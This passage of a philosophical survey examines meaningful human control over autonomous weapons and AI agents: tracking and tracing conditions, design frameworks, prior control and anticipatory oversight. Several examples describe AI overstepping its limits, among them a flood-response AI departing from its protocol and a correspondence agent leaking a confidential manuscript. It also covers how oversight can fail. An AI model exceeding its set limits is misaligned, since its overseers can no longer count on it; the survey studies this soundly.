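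Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also give an air-defence example from the Falklands war, though without citing a source. They write that a British naval defence system classified an Argentine Exocet missile as friendly because allies used the same type. Whether or not the account is accurate, it distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse: whether a missile belongs to the enemy, which gave the commanders reason to shoot it down, and its make, which the system responded to.

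Tracking does not have to be perfect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow systems that work with probabilities, provided that someone sets a reasonable threshold for reliability. That threshold depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. Suppose that software recognises 99 in every 100 missiles and mistakes one airliner in every 100 for a missile. If a thousand airliners pass for every missile, the software will misidentify about ten airliners for each missile it recognises, though it might do well over an empty desert.

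In its official form, the tracking condition requires a system to respond demonstrably and verifiably to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The number of layers of software or machinery between a person and the final effect does not matter. The reasons must be human, but the definition does not specify whose. A car that cannot be driven above the speed limit overrides a driver who wants to speed, but it may be tracking the reasons of the legislators who set the limit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be good, so a system can track reasons faithfully and still serve a bad cause. A system that reliably does good without responding to reasons is not under meaningful human control. They compare such a system to a person acting under a powerful drug, whose behaviour comes from their own mind but not from their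 judgment.

### Tracing

The second condition adapts Fischer and Ravizza's idea that the process must be one's own. A drunk driver who causes a crash may be unable to drive carefully at that moment, but we trace his responsibility back to his earlier choice to drink when he knew he would drive. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, we would trace responsibility to that person.

Philosophers mostly use tracing to connect one person's actions at different times. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven need it to work across many people and machines. They use van den Hoven's earlier example of an airliner's collision-avoidance system. In a split-second emergency, the pilot normally defers to the system but can override it. If the system then prevents the pilot from avoiding a collision, the pilot may still be responsible for having failed to check beforehand whether it would let them do what they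 ought to do. No pilot can check everything, so pilots rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of these people neglected their part, responsibility traces back to that person. Designers must therefore build systems that let users make such checks.

*Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of doctors' attitudes to decision-support software, gives the 2018 wording of the condition. Under that wording, a system's actions should be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" in at least one person who designs or interacts with the system. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) also ask for technical understanding. In a later version by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, the person must be able to understand what the system can do and to appreciate their responsibility for its behaviour.

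Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, observes that the theory deliberately leaves open whether a person must understand a system's inner logic or only know how it typically behaves. The difference matters a great deal for machine learning, because almost nobody could meet the stricter standard for a large neural network, whereas a careful tester could meet the looser one.

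### Reasons near and far

People usually have many reasons for one action. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio discuss a car that steers right. The driver wants to leave the motorway so that she can go home, get an early night and do well at work the next day. They arrange such reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. Proximal reasons are simpler and closer in time to the action, like the intention to steer right. Distal reasons include plans, values and the norms of a society. The scale has no exact definition, but it helps show how a machine can respond to one of its user's reasons and ignore another.

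Either a person or an automated system can drive a dual-mode vehicle. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, use this case to show that a car can respond faultlessly to proximal reasons, those for slowing, merging or yielding, and still fail the driver's distal reason, her plan to arrive home safely rather than quickly. For example, the car might take an icy back road because it is four minutes shorter. When a pedestrian steps out, it brakes, and it would not have braked if the road had been clear, so it tracks the proximal reason. But it would have taken the same road if the driver had cared only about speed. Her wish to arrive safely made no difference to the route, so the car did not track it, even if she gets home unharmed.

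Kozlovski reports a simple rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest for conflicts between reasons. The car should act on a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one, and among the reasons that pass this test it should act on the most proximal. In their example, Lucy wants to drive her car herself, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes back control, because her wish to drive now conflicts with the more distal reason of safety.

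Lucy's case is easy because safety is both more distal and more important. But a more distal reason is not always more important. For example, a driver's ambition to set a record for her journey home is more distal than her intention to brake for a cyclist. The rule protects the cyclist only if a norm of road safety is more distal than that ambition. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that which distal reasons a car should track is a normative question, and that reasonable people may disagree about it.

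### The air-defence unit under both conditions

Suppose again that the unit's software has labelled an airliner a hostile missile and the commander has ordered a launch. Applying the two conditions leads to different verdicts on different parts of the unit.

| Condition | Test | Result for the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking of facts | Would the label be different if the object were an airliner? | No, so the unit fails |
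| Tracking of proximal reasons | Would the interceptor stay put if the commander intended to hold fire? | Yes, because it launches only on her order |
| Tracking of distal reasons | Does the commitment to spare civilians change what the unit does? | Only if somebody finds out that the object is an airliner |
| Tracing: understanding | Does anybody know how and when the software mislabels aircraft? | The engineers may; the commander does not |
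| Tracing: responsibility | Does that person accept that they may have to answer for a launch? | The commander does; the engineers may never have thought of it |

The commander's finger on the button satisfies only the second row. Checking each row is better than asking whether she is in the loop, because each of the other rows describes something that somebody could change. A second sensor would help with the facts, and a briefing on the software's known errors would help with understanding.

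Of the three purposes of meaningful human control, tracking mainly serves safety. A unit that would hold fire for an airliner is safer for passengers whether or not anyone could be blamed for hitting one. Tracing mainly serves responsibility, since it requires a person who can fairly be held accountable. It also helps with safety, though less directly, because people who understand a system and expect to answer for it have good reason to fix it.

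It is less clear whether this kind of control ensures respect for the people affected. In a unit that tracks the right reasons, the passengers' lives affect what the unit does, which is one way of taking them seriously. But software could hold fire on its own without anyone thinking about the passengers. Sparrow holds that a human must consider the particular person whose life is at stake, and neither condition requires this.

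### Turning the conditions into designs

An engineer cannot build a system from the instruction to track human moral reasons. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group that includes engineers, philosophers and designers, looked for more concrete requirements. They worked backwards from the two conditions, collected ideas for meeting them, and grouped the ideas into four properties:

1. The system has an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate, and the AI keeps within it.
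2. The people and the AI have appropriate and mutually compatible representations, for instance of the task and of each other.
3. A person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.
4. There are explicit links between what the AI does and what people who are aware of their moral responsibility do.

The first property adapts an idea from automated driving. Carmakers specify an "operational design domain", which is the set of roads, weather and traffic they designed the automation for. Outside it, the human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to specify moral limits too. A hammer can drive a nail or injure someone, and only the first use is acceptable. People know this from common sense, but someone has to write down the moral limits for an AI system.

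Two imagined products illustrate the properties. One is a car that can complete whole journeys by itself. Its driver must supervise constantly and take over on request, but can take their hands off the wheel, and the car does not monitor their attention. Its manufacturer advertises how much the car can do alone. The car does badly on the second property because the advertising encourages drivers to underestimate how much supervision it needs, and the car has no information about the driver. It also does badly on the third. The driver has full authority to take over, but someone who has had nothing to do for an hour may not be able to act in time, and it would be unfair to hold them fully responsible.

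The other product screens job applicants. Candidates record answers to set questions, and software scores their faces, words and tone of voice for traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. The developers trained it on interviews with the company's current employees and their annual evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software shortlists the candidates who reach it. Neither the employer nor the candidates get an explanation of the scores. One of the employer's aims is a more diverse workforce, but software that learns from current employees may favour candidates who resemble them. If so, the company would get the same shortlist whether or not it cared about diversity, which is a failure of tracking. The fourth property is also missing, because although a manager set the pass mark, no one can connect a particular rejection to a judgment that somebody made and understood.

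Both products might satisfy a rule requiring human involvement, so checking for the properties reveals faults that such a rule would miss. But the properties came from structured brainstorming, and trials are needed to find out whether systems that have them cause less harm.

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) tries to give engineers in any field a common procedure. He reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, compared the theory with five related ideas such as certification and contestable AI, and consulted six experts about which ideas to include. From this he derived nine principles. Some restate parts of the theory, including tracking, tracing and the distinction between proximal and distal. In others, he asks designers to involve a wide range of stakeholders, consider the whole system, not only the machine,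 and make clear how people and machines divide the work. He also adds redundancy (backups in case something fails), which he says the theory had lacked.

His framework maps who can influence a machine, arranged by distance. The machine, its user and any remote supervisor are at the centre. Around them are the manufacturers, those who train users, and the machine's working environment. Governments, regulators and the public are furthest out. Engineers first identify these parts for their own system. They then examine the control that people and machines exert close to the operation, the influence of those further away, the chain of people who can act and understand, and finally the system's response to human reasons.

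Calvert also distinguishes two ways control can improve over time. In "distal updating", people outside the operation deliberately change it, such as by revising the software or retraining the crew. In "proximal updating", the user or the machine learns from experience. The two can interfere with each other. An air-defence crew might spend a year learning which aircraft the software tends to mislabel, but that knowledge may no longer apply if the manufacturer replaces the software. A machine that keeps learning can also drift from the behaviour its designers understood, so someone who met the tracing condition at the outset may no longer meet it.

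The framework deals much better with tracing than with tracking, which is the more original half of the theory. Calvert says that tracking is harder to capture, and that people must still define the relevant reasons for each system and confirm that the system acts on them. A company could put every person and institution on the map without establishing that its machine responds to any of their reasons.

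### Motivating and normative reasons

The conditionals do not specify whether *R* is a motivating reason or a normative one. Motivating reasons are the considerations on which a person acts. Normative reasons are considerations that actually count in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on them. The two differ in the airliner case. The commander orders the launch because she believes that a missile is coming and wants to stop it. Without that belief there would have been no launch, so the unit tracks her motivating reason. But it does not respond to the normative reason against launching, which is that the aircraft is full of passengers.

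Herman Veluwenkamp, a philosopher and one of Cavalcante Siebert's co-authors, raised this ambiguity in 2022. He noticed that people explaining what a system should track tended to list intentions, plans and goals, which are mental states or close to them. He argues that the theory has to be about normative reasons because guidance control is about them. For example, a drug addict with an irresistible craving acts on a motivating reason, since she wants a high and believes that the drug will provide it. If tracking motivating reasons were enough for control, she would have it, but she lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop.

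Kozlovski thinks this goes too far for some machines. A gambling addict might tell his car to take him to a casino so that he can bet his child's college fund. He has very strong normative reasons not to go, but few people would want a car that refused to take him. Kozlovski suggests that a moral operational design domain could exclude a passenger's choice of destination from the moral questions the car has to handle. One could also say that the gambler's right to decide where he goes is itself a normative reason, in which case the car tracks normative reasons when it obeys him. Veluwenkamp's view would then still hold, but it would give engineers less guidance, because they would have to settle what people are entitled to decide before they knew what the machine should do.

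Veluwenkamp's second argument concerns who is responsible. Suppose you have a reason to visit a woman in hospital because she is your mother. This reason is agent-relative, since it applies to you and not to a stranger. If the reason is just that a visit would make her happy, it is agent-neutral, and a stranger who could cheer her up as much would have the same reason. Classical utilitarians believe that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Veluwenkamp argues that this causes trouble for the theory:

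1. An account of meaningful human control should enable us to say who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Advocates of the theory give tracking an important role in this, because they hold that the people whose reasons a system tracks are in control of it.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play this role, because the operator's reasons are the designer's reasons too.
4. So the theory, as its advocates defend it, is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

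Veluwenkamp identifies three possible solutions. Advocates could insist that some reasons are agent-relative, but that would rule out a popular family of moral theories. They could say that systems should track motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, but then they could no longer use guidance control to support their view. The third option, which he prefers, is to stop using tracking to decide who is responsible and rely only on tracing for that.

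Baum and colleagues offer another reply, arguing that reasons attach to people through their roles. A rule of confidentiality may rest on considerations that apply to everyone, but it binds the head of a research group as a member of her institution. A system that tracks the reasons that come with her role is therefore tracking her reasons. They accept that this restricts the theory to cases in which someone occupies such a role. They use the theory to work out how people might set limits for AI agents in advance.

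This reply does not settle much in the air-defence unit, because sparing civilians is part of the commander's role, the operator's role and the role of the officers who wrote the standing orders. Finding out which of them is responsible for the airliner means asking who had the duty to check the label and whether they were able to. Those questions concern duties and understanding, so they belong to tracing. Veluwenkamp's preferred solution therefore seems right, and the theory loses little by adopting it, because tracking can serve safety without also having to identify someone to blame.

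### When reasons do not settle what to do

Kozlovski takes tracking to involve identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them and acting on the result. He objects that the weighing may not produce a result. He uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone has to choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and for many people it would not. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and thinks it is common. More information or computing power would not remove it.

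He asks whether software could advise an officer on how to deal with mutinous soldiers who have not received their pay. The officer might negotiate or punish them, and has to consider justice, deterrence and the state of the unit. A programmer could give each consideration a number and add them up, but justice and deterrence have no common unit of measurement, so the total would be arbitrary. Restricting the system to normative reasons does not help, because these are often the reasons that fail to settle the choice. A moral operational design domain removes some reasons from consideration, but those that remain can still conflict, with none outweighing the others.

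Kozlovski argues that the proximal–distal scale could avoid the problem only by giving every reason a precise value, which requires a common unit. This is a little unfair, since Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's rule only requires ranking reasons, and one can say that a plan is more distal than an intention without measuring either. However, ranking does not help when two equally distal reasons conflict, as when an air-defence unit must weigh danger to the city below against danger to an aircraft it cannot identify.

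The tracking condition can be kept in a weaker form, which requires only that a system never do what the relevant reasons rule out. Reasons usually rule out some actions even when they do not pick out one best action. On this version, the unit must not shoot down a known airliner, and the officer's software must not recommend executing soldiers for asking about their wages. But the weaker condition would help the company that screens job applicants very little, because it has to choose among many acceptable people.

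Tracing becomes difficult when a person has to answer for a machine's recommendation. Kozlovski distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. Someone is accountable for a decision if it is appropriate to blame them for it, answerable if they can justify it, and responsible in the sense of attributability if it expresses their values. He discusses Herbert, a personnel manager who rejects an applicant, April, because an accredited program recommended rejecting her. The program is biased against Black women, but Herbert cannot see how it works and has good grounds to believe that it is unbiased. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is not responsible for the discrimination in any of the three senses.

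The usual remedy is to have the program explain itself. Kozlovski thinks this may be enough for accountability, because an explanation can reveal that a recommendation rests on a clearly bad reason, such as April's race. It may not be enough for the other two. Suppose a program recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another and cites the first patient's age. The doctor can repeat this reason, but if other considerations favour the second patient and weighing the considerations does not settle the matter, she still cannot say why the first should have the organ. She may also stop questioning the program, because its recommendation is never clearly wrong. Kozlovski notes that Santoni de Sio himself considers explainable algorithms neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps.

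Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research but outlines three options. Designers could have systems detect such cases and pass them to a person, although a system that did this constantly would not be very useful. They could also build in one of the methods that philosophers have proposed for hard choices. One method is to adopt a more precise standard, knowing that others would have been just as legitimate. Another comes from Ruth Chang, who thinks a person can create a new reason for an option by committing to it. Finally, the theory's advocates could find a way to apply it without putting reasons at the centre. Kozlovski thinks this might work for tracing in some systems but sees no way to avoid reasons in tracking.

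Chang's idea suggests a task for humans that does not require them to be more accurate than machines. If neither patient's claim is stronger, someone has to commit to one. A hospital's transplant committee could adopt and publish a policy for such cases. The doctor could then justify the recommendation by citing the policy as a commitment that people made and can revise.

### What remains of the objection from extended agency

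Much of the case against individual control does not apply to this theory, which already assumes that people and technologies reach decisions together. The theory also does not require one party to have power over another. Tracking depends on whether the unit's behaviour varies with human reasons, and it can vary with them even while the radar shapes what the commander thinks.

Soltanzadeh's objection that reasons do not simply form in a human head is more damaging. Tracking is worth having only if the reasons do not come from the machine that tracks them. In the earlier example, a targeting system led officers to want a high daily count of targets. The system delivers what they want, and would deliver something else if they wanted something else. It therefore tracks their wishes, even though it helped to produce them.

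Fischer and Ravizza guard against this by requiring that the process behind a decision be the person's own, which excludes decisions that result from manipulation, subliminal persuasion or strong nudging. When Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned that condition into tracing, they shifted the emphasis to whether somebody understands the system. An engineer could understand the targeting system well and accept responsibility for it without anyone having asked how it affects the officers' aims. The theory could restore the safeguard by requiring that people would still accept how they formed the reasons a system tracks if they knew how the system had influenced them.

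Veluwenkamp's reading also helps, because it takes tracking to concern normative reasons. A system then does not meet the tracking condition by satisfying wishes it has distorted, since civilians' lives are a reason against an attack however much the officers want a high count. Someone still has to decide which facts are reasons and how the machine should recognise them, and they may rely on other machines to do so. But they can decide months before an attack, when there is time to consult people who have never used the system.

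Tracing, meanwhile, requires an individual to have the necessary understanding, which in a large organisation may be divided among several people. In the example of the thousand airliners, an engineer might know that the software mislabels one airliner in a hundred, and an officer might know how many airliners cross the area, but neither would know that about ten in every eleven "hostile" labels will be false. The condition can be met by "one or more" people, but its wording leaves open whether they meet it when each has only part of the understanding. The engineer and the officer could work out the figure in a few minutes if somebody had assigned them to meet.

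## Control exercised by organisations, and in advance

The organisation that employs the engineer and the officer has to arrange for them to meet. In a second family of proposals, control lies in organisations, in teams of people and machines, and in decisions people make long before a machine acts. These proposals can explain how people might control a machine that nobody is watching. Their weakness is that almost any large institution with a rule book could claim to satisfy them.

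### Many decisions before the last one

Merel Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, criticises the debate for concentrating on the moment of attack, although people make most of the decisions that shape an attack earlier. NATO doctrine divides deliberate targeting into six phases: a commander sets objectives, analysts develop targets, specialists work out which weapons would suit them, the commander decides and assigns forces, crews plan and carry out the mission, and staff assess the result. A pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb on coordinates that others supplied may never see the target. If meaningful human control required the pilot to judge the target personally, much ordinary bombing would already lack it. Ekelhof therefore places control in the whole targeting process.

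A process with many decision points does not necessarily have many checks, and the organisation chart does not show how many it has. Suppose three reviewers each catch nine errors in ten. If each examines the evidence afresh, one error in a thousand gets past all three. If the second and third read only the first reviewer's summary, they may catch nothing the first missed, in which case one error in ten gets through.

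Life-cycle models also cover the design and testing of a system, and the review of what it did. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum published one in 2021 as a grid of three periods (before, during and after deployment) and three layers (technical, socio-technical and governance). In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) point out that one box in the grid had no named mechanism. They think continuous auditing of AI could help to fill this gap in governance. They also complain that writing on meaningful human control is hard to turn into guidance for anyone in particular because it covers all three periods. The grid makes missing mechanisms easy to see, but it sets no standard for how well a mechanism has to work to fill a box.

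### Control as teamwork

Tsamados and colleagues concentrate on the period of use, for which the usual model is supervisory control. The engineer Thomas Sheridan broke this down into five steps: the supervisor plans a task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the machine, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Tsamados and colleagues argue that supervisory control suits foundation models badly. These AI models, trained on vast datasets and adaptable to many tasks, process data too fast for a supervisor to follow and are poor at recognising which tasks are beyond them. Their behaviour also varies so much that a supervisor may not know what is normal, and so cannot spot when something is wrong. Yet they depend on people more than older automation did, because somebody has to phrase the request, check the answer and try again.

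Tsamados and colleagues call stepping in to correct a machine "negative control". They want to add "positive control", in which people contribute throughout to what the system does, so that a human–machine team produces control together. The team's members need compatible understandings of the task, of who does what and of each other's limits. They have to share information about changes, such as a sensor fault or an exhausted operator. They have to be able to commit to a course of action, so that a departure from it is a sign of trouble. Over repeated missions, they also have to develop conventions, which make behaviour more predictable and help to identify conditions that call for tighter limits.

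An air-defence unit could use this advice. If the manufacturer promised not to change the software during a deployment, a sudden change in its labels would suggest a fault or an attack.

The evidence for teaming is thin, as Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a review of 76 empirical studies, which found that most of the research took place in laboratories, with simulated command posts and rescue games. Researchers have also mainly studied how well teams perform, and lack clear measures of whether a team behaves lawfully. Teaming also suits work in which a person writes each request and checks each answer better than work in which an AI agent runs unattended for hours, because the person is then hardly a teammate.

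#### When a person and a device form one system

Calling control a joint product leaves open when a person and a machine form one controlling system and when they merely affect each other. Gentry, in *Extended Control Systems*, starts from the philosopher Joshua Shepherd's account of control, on which control comes in degrees. An agent's control over what it does depends on three things:

1. how closely its behaviour matches its goal;
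2. how wide a range of circumstances it could repeat this in;
3. whether the match comes about in the normal way.

The third condition deals with luck. A basketball player whose shot goes in only because of a gust of wind did not control the result, even though it matched the player's goal.

A camera's autofocus can meet these conditions. In the common type that Gentry describes, the camera splits light from an out-of-focus subject into two images and compares them on a sensor. It calculates how far apart they are, sends a correction to the lens, and repeats this until the images coincide. The autofocus keeps adjusting the lens while a sprinter runs past, which few photographers could do by hand.

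The photographer and the camera together form an extended control system if they meet three criteria. The device must process information about what it controls, so that it can maintain control on its own. The person must have reasonable expectations of what the device will do. Someone who expected a camera to shoot fire from its lens would not extend their control by using it, but a photographer need not know how autofocus works. Finally, the person must delegate a subtask of their own goal to the device, as someone who wants clear photographs delegates focusing to the camera. Gentry presents these criteria as minimal benchmarks and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

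Critics of the extended mind object that a causal connection between two things does not make them parts of one thing. Gentry replies with the philosopher Robert Wilson's idea that a group can make up a single agent if the group and its members taken together perform exactly the same action. For example, a photographer and camera together take a focused picture, and so does the system they make up. This reply comes close to assuming its conclusion, because someone who denies that the pair is a single system will also deny that such a system took the picture.

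The criteria are still useful for examining the air-defence commander. She delegates the labelling of objects to software, which processes information about them. She may well expect a "hostile" label to be right, but in busy airspace most such labels are false, so her expectation would be unreasonable and her control would not extend to the labelling. The army could help by telling her the error rate. It could do less about another difference from photography. A photographer can see in the viewfinder whether the picture is sharp, but the commander may learn that the label was wrong only after the interceptor has hit. Gentry takes no position on whether extended control brings moral responsibility with it, so the account does not establish who would be responsible for such a mistake.

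#### Hybrid collective agents

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) makes a bolder claim, that people and AI can together be a collective agent with intentions of its own. Traditional theories of collective agency require the participants to have the right mental states, such as intentions to act together, and so exclude AI from the start. The article proposes three criteria that do not require the AI to be conscious:

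- *Goal alignment*: the people and the AI pursue the same goals.
- *Functional complementarity*: each contributes something the other lacks, as when software finds patterns in scans and a doctor understands the patient's circumstances.
- *Stable interactivity*: they go on working together reliably and adjust to each other when conditions change.

Unlike the hybrid-agency thesis, this proposal allows the people in such a hybrid to remain agents, who can adjust the AI and steer the hybrid towards different goals.

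One objection is that too much will then count as part of the agent, which philosophers call "cognitive bloat". If contributing to a scholar's thinking were enough, the Google and Wikipedia servers she constantly relies on while writing a paper would be part of her mind. The article's answer is that a component belongs to the agent only if it is inseparably integrated into the system's processing and indispensable to it. This excludes Wikipedia, but it may also exclude the article's own examples. If a hospital can go back to reading scans without software, the software is not indispensable, however closely the doctors work with it.

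Being a good collective agent can also conflict with being under control. The article describes a hypothetical flood response in which drones and human operators work together. The AI departs from the preset protocol to evacuate people first, which the article treats as evidence of genuine agency. The officials who wrote the protocol might be pleased with the result, but they could no longer count on the system to stay within the limits they set.

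### The bow-tie model

A crew belongs to an army, which belongs to a society that makes its laws. In *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) try to show all these levels in one diagram. They borrow its shape from the analysis of industrial accidents, where engineers draw a dangerous event as the knot of a bow tie, with what leads up to it on the left and its consequences, and the measures that limit them, on the right. Flemisch and colleagues put a critical situation in the knot, together with the people and machines dealing with it. Around this they nest larger systems, from organisations and societies up to the whole planet. An army can appear on the left, when it trains its crews, and on the right, when it investigates what they did.

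They define controlling a situation as having enough influence to make it develop, or stay, as the controller prefers. They also distinguish effective from meaningful control. A drug dealer may control his attack dog very effectively, but they reserve "meaningful" for cases like a police officer with a well-trained police dog.

The model separates direct control from prior control. A driver with her hands on the wheel has direct control, and so does a president who can call off a distant raid while watching it. Rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may use force, are a form of prior control. Societies and armed forces write them, crews learn them or engineers build them into software, and courts may apply them afterwards. Direct control works by feedback, like a thermostat. Prior control relies on prediction, like setting a heater in the morning according to the weather forecast,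 so it works less well when the prediction is wrong.

Flemisch and colleagues concede that prior control weakens over time and as systems and situations become more complex, until most people would no longer call it effective or meaningful. They discuss Horowitz and Scharre's proposal to confine prior control to certain geographic areas, but suspect this might not satisfy a law requiring control to be meaningful as well as effective.

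### Limits first, inspection afterwards

Wood (2025) is more optimistic about prior control, arguing that limits set beforehand can keep responsibility clear even without human supervision. This argument has some merit. If an officer confines a munition to ten minutes over empty sea, others can ask her to justify that decision even if nobody watches the munition. Sending one to circle over a town for nine hours is harder to justify, because her limits exclude so little. Prior limits can make clear who is responsible in both cases, but they do much for safety only in the first.

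Baum and colleagues apply the same approach to AI agents, which pursue goals through long series of actions. An agent has little point if a person must approve every action, but harm may build up unnoticed if a person only checks overall results from time to time. They instead propose anticipatory oversight, in which a person controls the agent in advance by setting its goals, its limits and the conditions under which it must call a human. The person then lets it act, inspects what it did and revises the instructions.

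They compare this with ordinary management, in which a manager sets goals and constraints, lets a subordinate do the work and assesses it afterwards. This works partly because the subordinate has absorbed the norms of a profession and can discuss what the manager wants. Nobody can rely on an AI agent to do either, so the instructions have to state much of what a manager could leave unsaid.

#### The correspondence agent

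The head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. It sorts her mail, drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests. She gives it what Baum and colleagues call a "normative agenda", which covers the purposes of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle what to do, and the conditions for referring a matter to her.

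Over a week, the agent declines a number of meetings, each time for a good reason, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the meetings it declines are with them. She can't see this pattern from any single refusal. When she reviews the whole week, she sees that the agent has been cutting students off from supervision, and realises that her agenda never mentioned her commitment to mentoring them. She might then reserve some hours for students and have the agent alert her if it turns down more than two of them in a week.

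The agent has also forwarded an unpublished manuscript half a dozen times. Each recipient was a fellow researcher with a reason to see it, but in total the agent shared confidential work far more widely than she would allow. Her mentoring and her duty of confidentiality are distal reasons, and the cycle of inspection and revision is meant to make the agent track them.

She could not have avoided all this by listing every rule at the start. For example, she allows the agent to decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but that permission should lapse when the journalist is an old collaborator. Baum and colleagues think reasons interact like this so often that no list would be complete, and that she will discover some of her commitments only when the agent violates them.

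An agenda also needs something to enforce it. Developers can train the agent to respond to the right considerations. They can build constraints into the way it makes decisions, or they can put safeguards around it, such as a monitor that stops it and calls a human. Without any effective mechanism, in the view of Baum and colleagues, an agenda is only a statement of intent. They identify four points at which the arrangement can fail:

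| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | She leaves out mentoring | The head of the group |
| Translation | The system cannot take up the agenda properly | It turns "give weight to mentoring" into "accept every student's request" | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent does not act on the agenda | It sends out a manuscript that she has told it to keep private | The provider |
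| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's record with the agenda | She skips her weekly check, or the logs are unreadable | The head of the group; the provider if the logs are at fault |

#### Answering without being at fault

Suppose that none of these failures occurs and a confidential draft still leaks, in a way that nothing in the agent's record had suggested. Baum and colleagues hold that the head of the group is responsible in a particular sense, which one of them, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, calls "strict moral answerability". She owes an explanation to people with standing to ask for one, such as the collaborator whose draft leaked. Her answerability is strict because she owes this even if she is not at fault. The argument can be set out in four steps:

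1. Her role gives her a duty to guard against certain kinds of harm, including leaks.
2. When she delegates work to an agent, she fulfils that duty by setting, inspecting and revising its agenda.
3. In doing so, she has an opportunity to respond to the reasons against leaks, even if she cannot foresee this one.
4. So she can be asked to answer for it.

David Shoemaker, a philosopher who writes on responsibility, would reject the third step. He thinks people are answerable only if they had the opportunity to respond to the relevant reasons in the situation itself, and an unforeseeable leak gives them no such opportunity. Kiener replies that people also have an earlier opportunity, when they can take precautions against harms of that type. A person who takes precautions is already responding to the reasons against such harms.

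Kiener's reply is plausible because answerability requires so little. The head of the group may be able to justify what happened, or to admit that something went wrong but show that nobody could fairly blame her. She might also show that the harm fell outside her role or that the agent did not cause it. If none of these applies, she can apologise. Bad luck affects which answers she can give, but she owes an answer either way.

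The idea fills part of the responsibility gap that Matthias described, because people are asked to explain before anyone decides whether to blame them. It also shows the neglected student some respect by giving them a right to ask why. But an explanation does not compensate anyone, and Baum and colleagues leave questions of liability open. An explanation also comes too late for the passengers of an airliner, although their families could demand one.

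### Where does the controlling system end?

If the commander lacks control over whether her unit spares an airliner, perhaps the unit has it, or the army, or the alliance that supplied the radar. Somebody further up could usually have done something, so anyone who keeps widening what counts as the system will eventually find control. But saying that a system this wide is under control may not help the commander or anyone else see what to change.

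Flemisch and colleagues propose widening the analysis until analysts expect no substantial effects at any larger scale. This gives analysts a reason to stop, but where they stop depends heavily on what they expect. When Flemisch and colleagues apply this rule to defence and economic systems, they find no good reason to stop short of the whole planet. They also include a box for space.

Gentry's method of starting from an action works better. Take the action of checking whether an object is an airliner in the minute before a launch. The system that performs it consists of the operator, the radar, the software and anyone they can reach within that minute. Deciding what error rate is acceptable over a city is a different action, and the system that performs it includes officers, engineers and perhaps ministers. The boundary moves when the action changes, but for each action it is reasonably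 definite. (Soltanzadeh's own answer is to distinguish levels of agency.)

When the boundary is drawn this way, an organisation cannot substitute control over one action for control over another. An alliance may have excellent control over which radars its members buy and still give the commander no way to check a label. This matters most when none of the people who set the rules has considered how little time she has.

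### Many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, it may be hard to hold any of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials. In one version, each person says that their part was small. Baum and colleagues answer that holding one person more responsible does not make the others less so. The head of the group and the company that provided her agent may each be fully answerable for the same leak. They expect that too many people will owe an answer, which they consider easier to manage than having none, since an organisation can decide whom to ask first.

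The problem is harder when everyone does their job properly, as the engineer and the officer did. Neither job included combining their figures. Strict answerability does not obviously help, because it covers only harms that a person's role requires them to guard against. If no role includes checking labels against local traffic, nobody has to answer for the omission. Organisations could avoid answerability by defining everyone's role narrowly.

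One reply is that dividing up the work is part of somebody's role. Whoever assigned the engineer and the officer their tasks had a duty to make sure the tasks together covered the foreseeable dangers, and has to answer if they did not. This extends the account beyond what Baum and colleagues claim for it. They analyse responsibility only where a single person is in charge, which leaves out cases like the air-defence unit, where several people share oversight or an institution is in charge.

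### An illusion of control

Prior control can create the appearance of control in two ways, one of which is paperwork. An organisation can write agendas, keep logs and hold inspections without changing what its machines do. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre". They think their requirements make it easier to recognise, though they do not claim to prevent it. An inspector can ask whether the agenda gives reasons, whether anyone has compared the agent's record with the agenda over time, and whether a revision changed anything.

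The other way is more troubling, because it can happen to someone entirely sincere. Suppose that the correspondence agent handles 240 messages a day and that its agenda fits 99 per cent of them. On average, 2.4 messages a day will be of a kind that the head of the group did not foresee. If such messages occur independently, at least one will arrive on about 91 per cent of days (1 − 0.99²⁴⁰), even though she wrote a very good agenda.

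She doesn't need to foresee each case if the agent recognises new cases and refers them to her. If it catches nine in ten of them, only about one gets through every four days, and she may find it when she inspects the record. Much depends on how well the agent recognises unfamiliar cases, which Tsamados and colleagues thought foundation models did badly.

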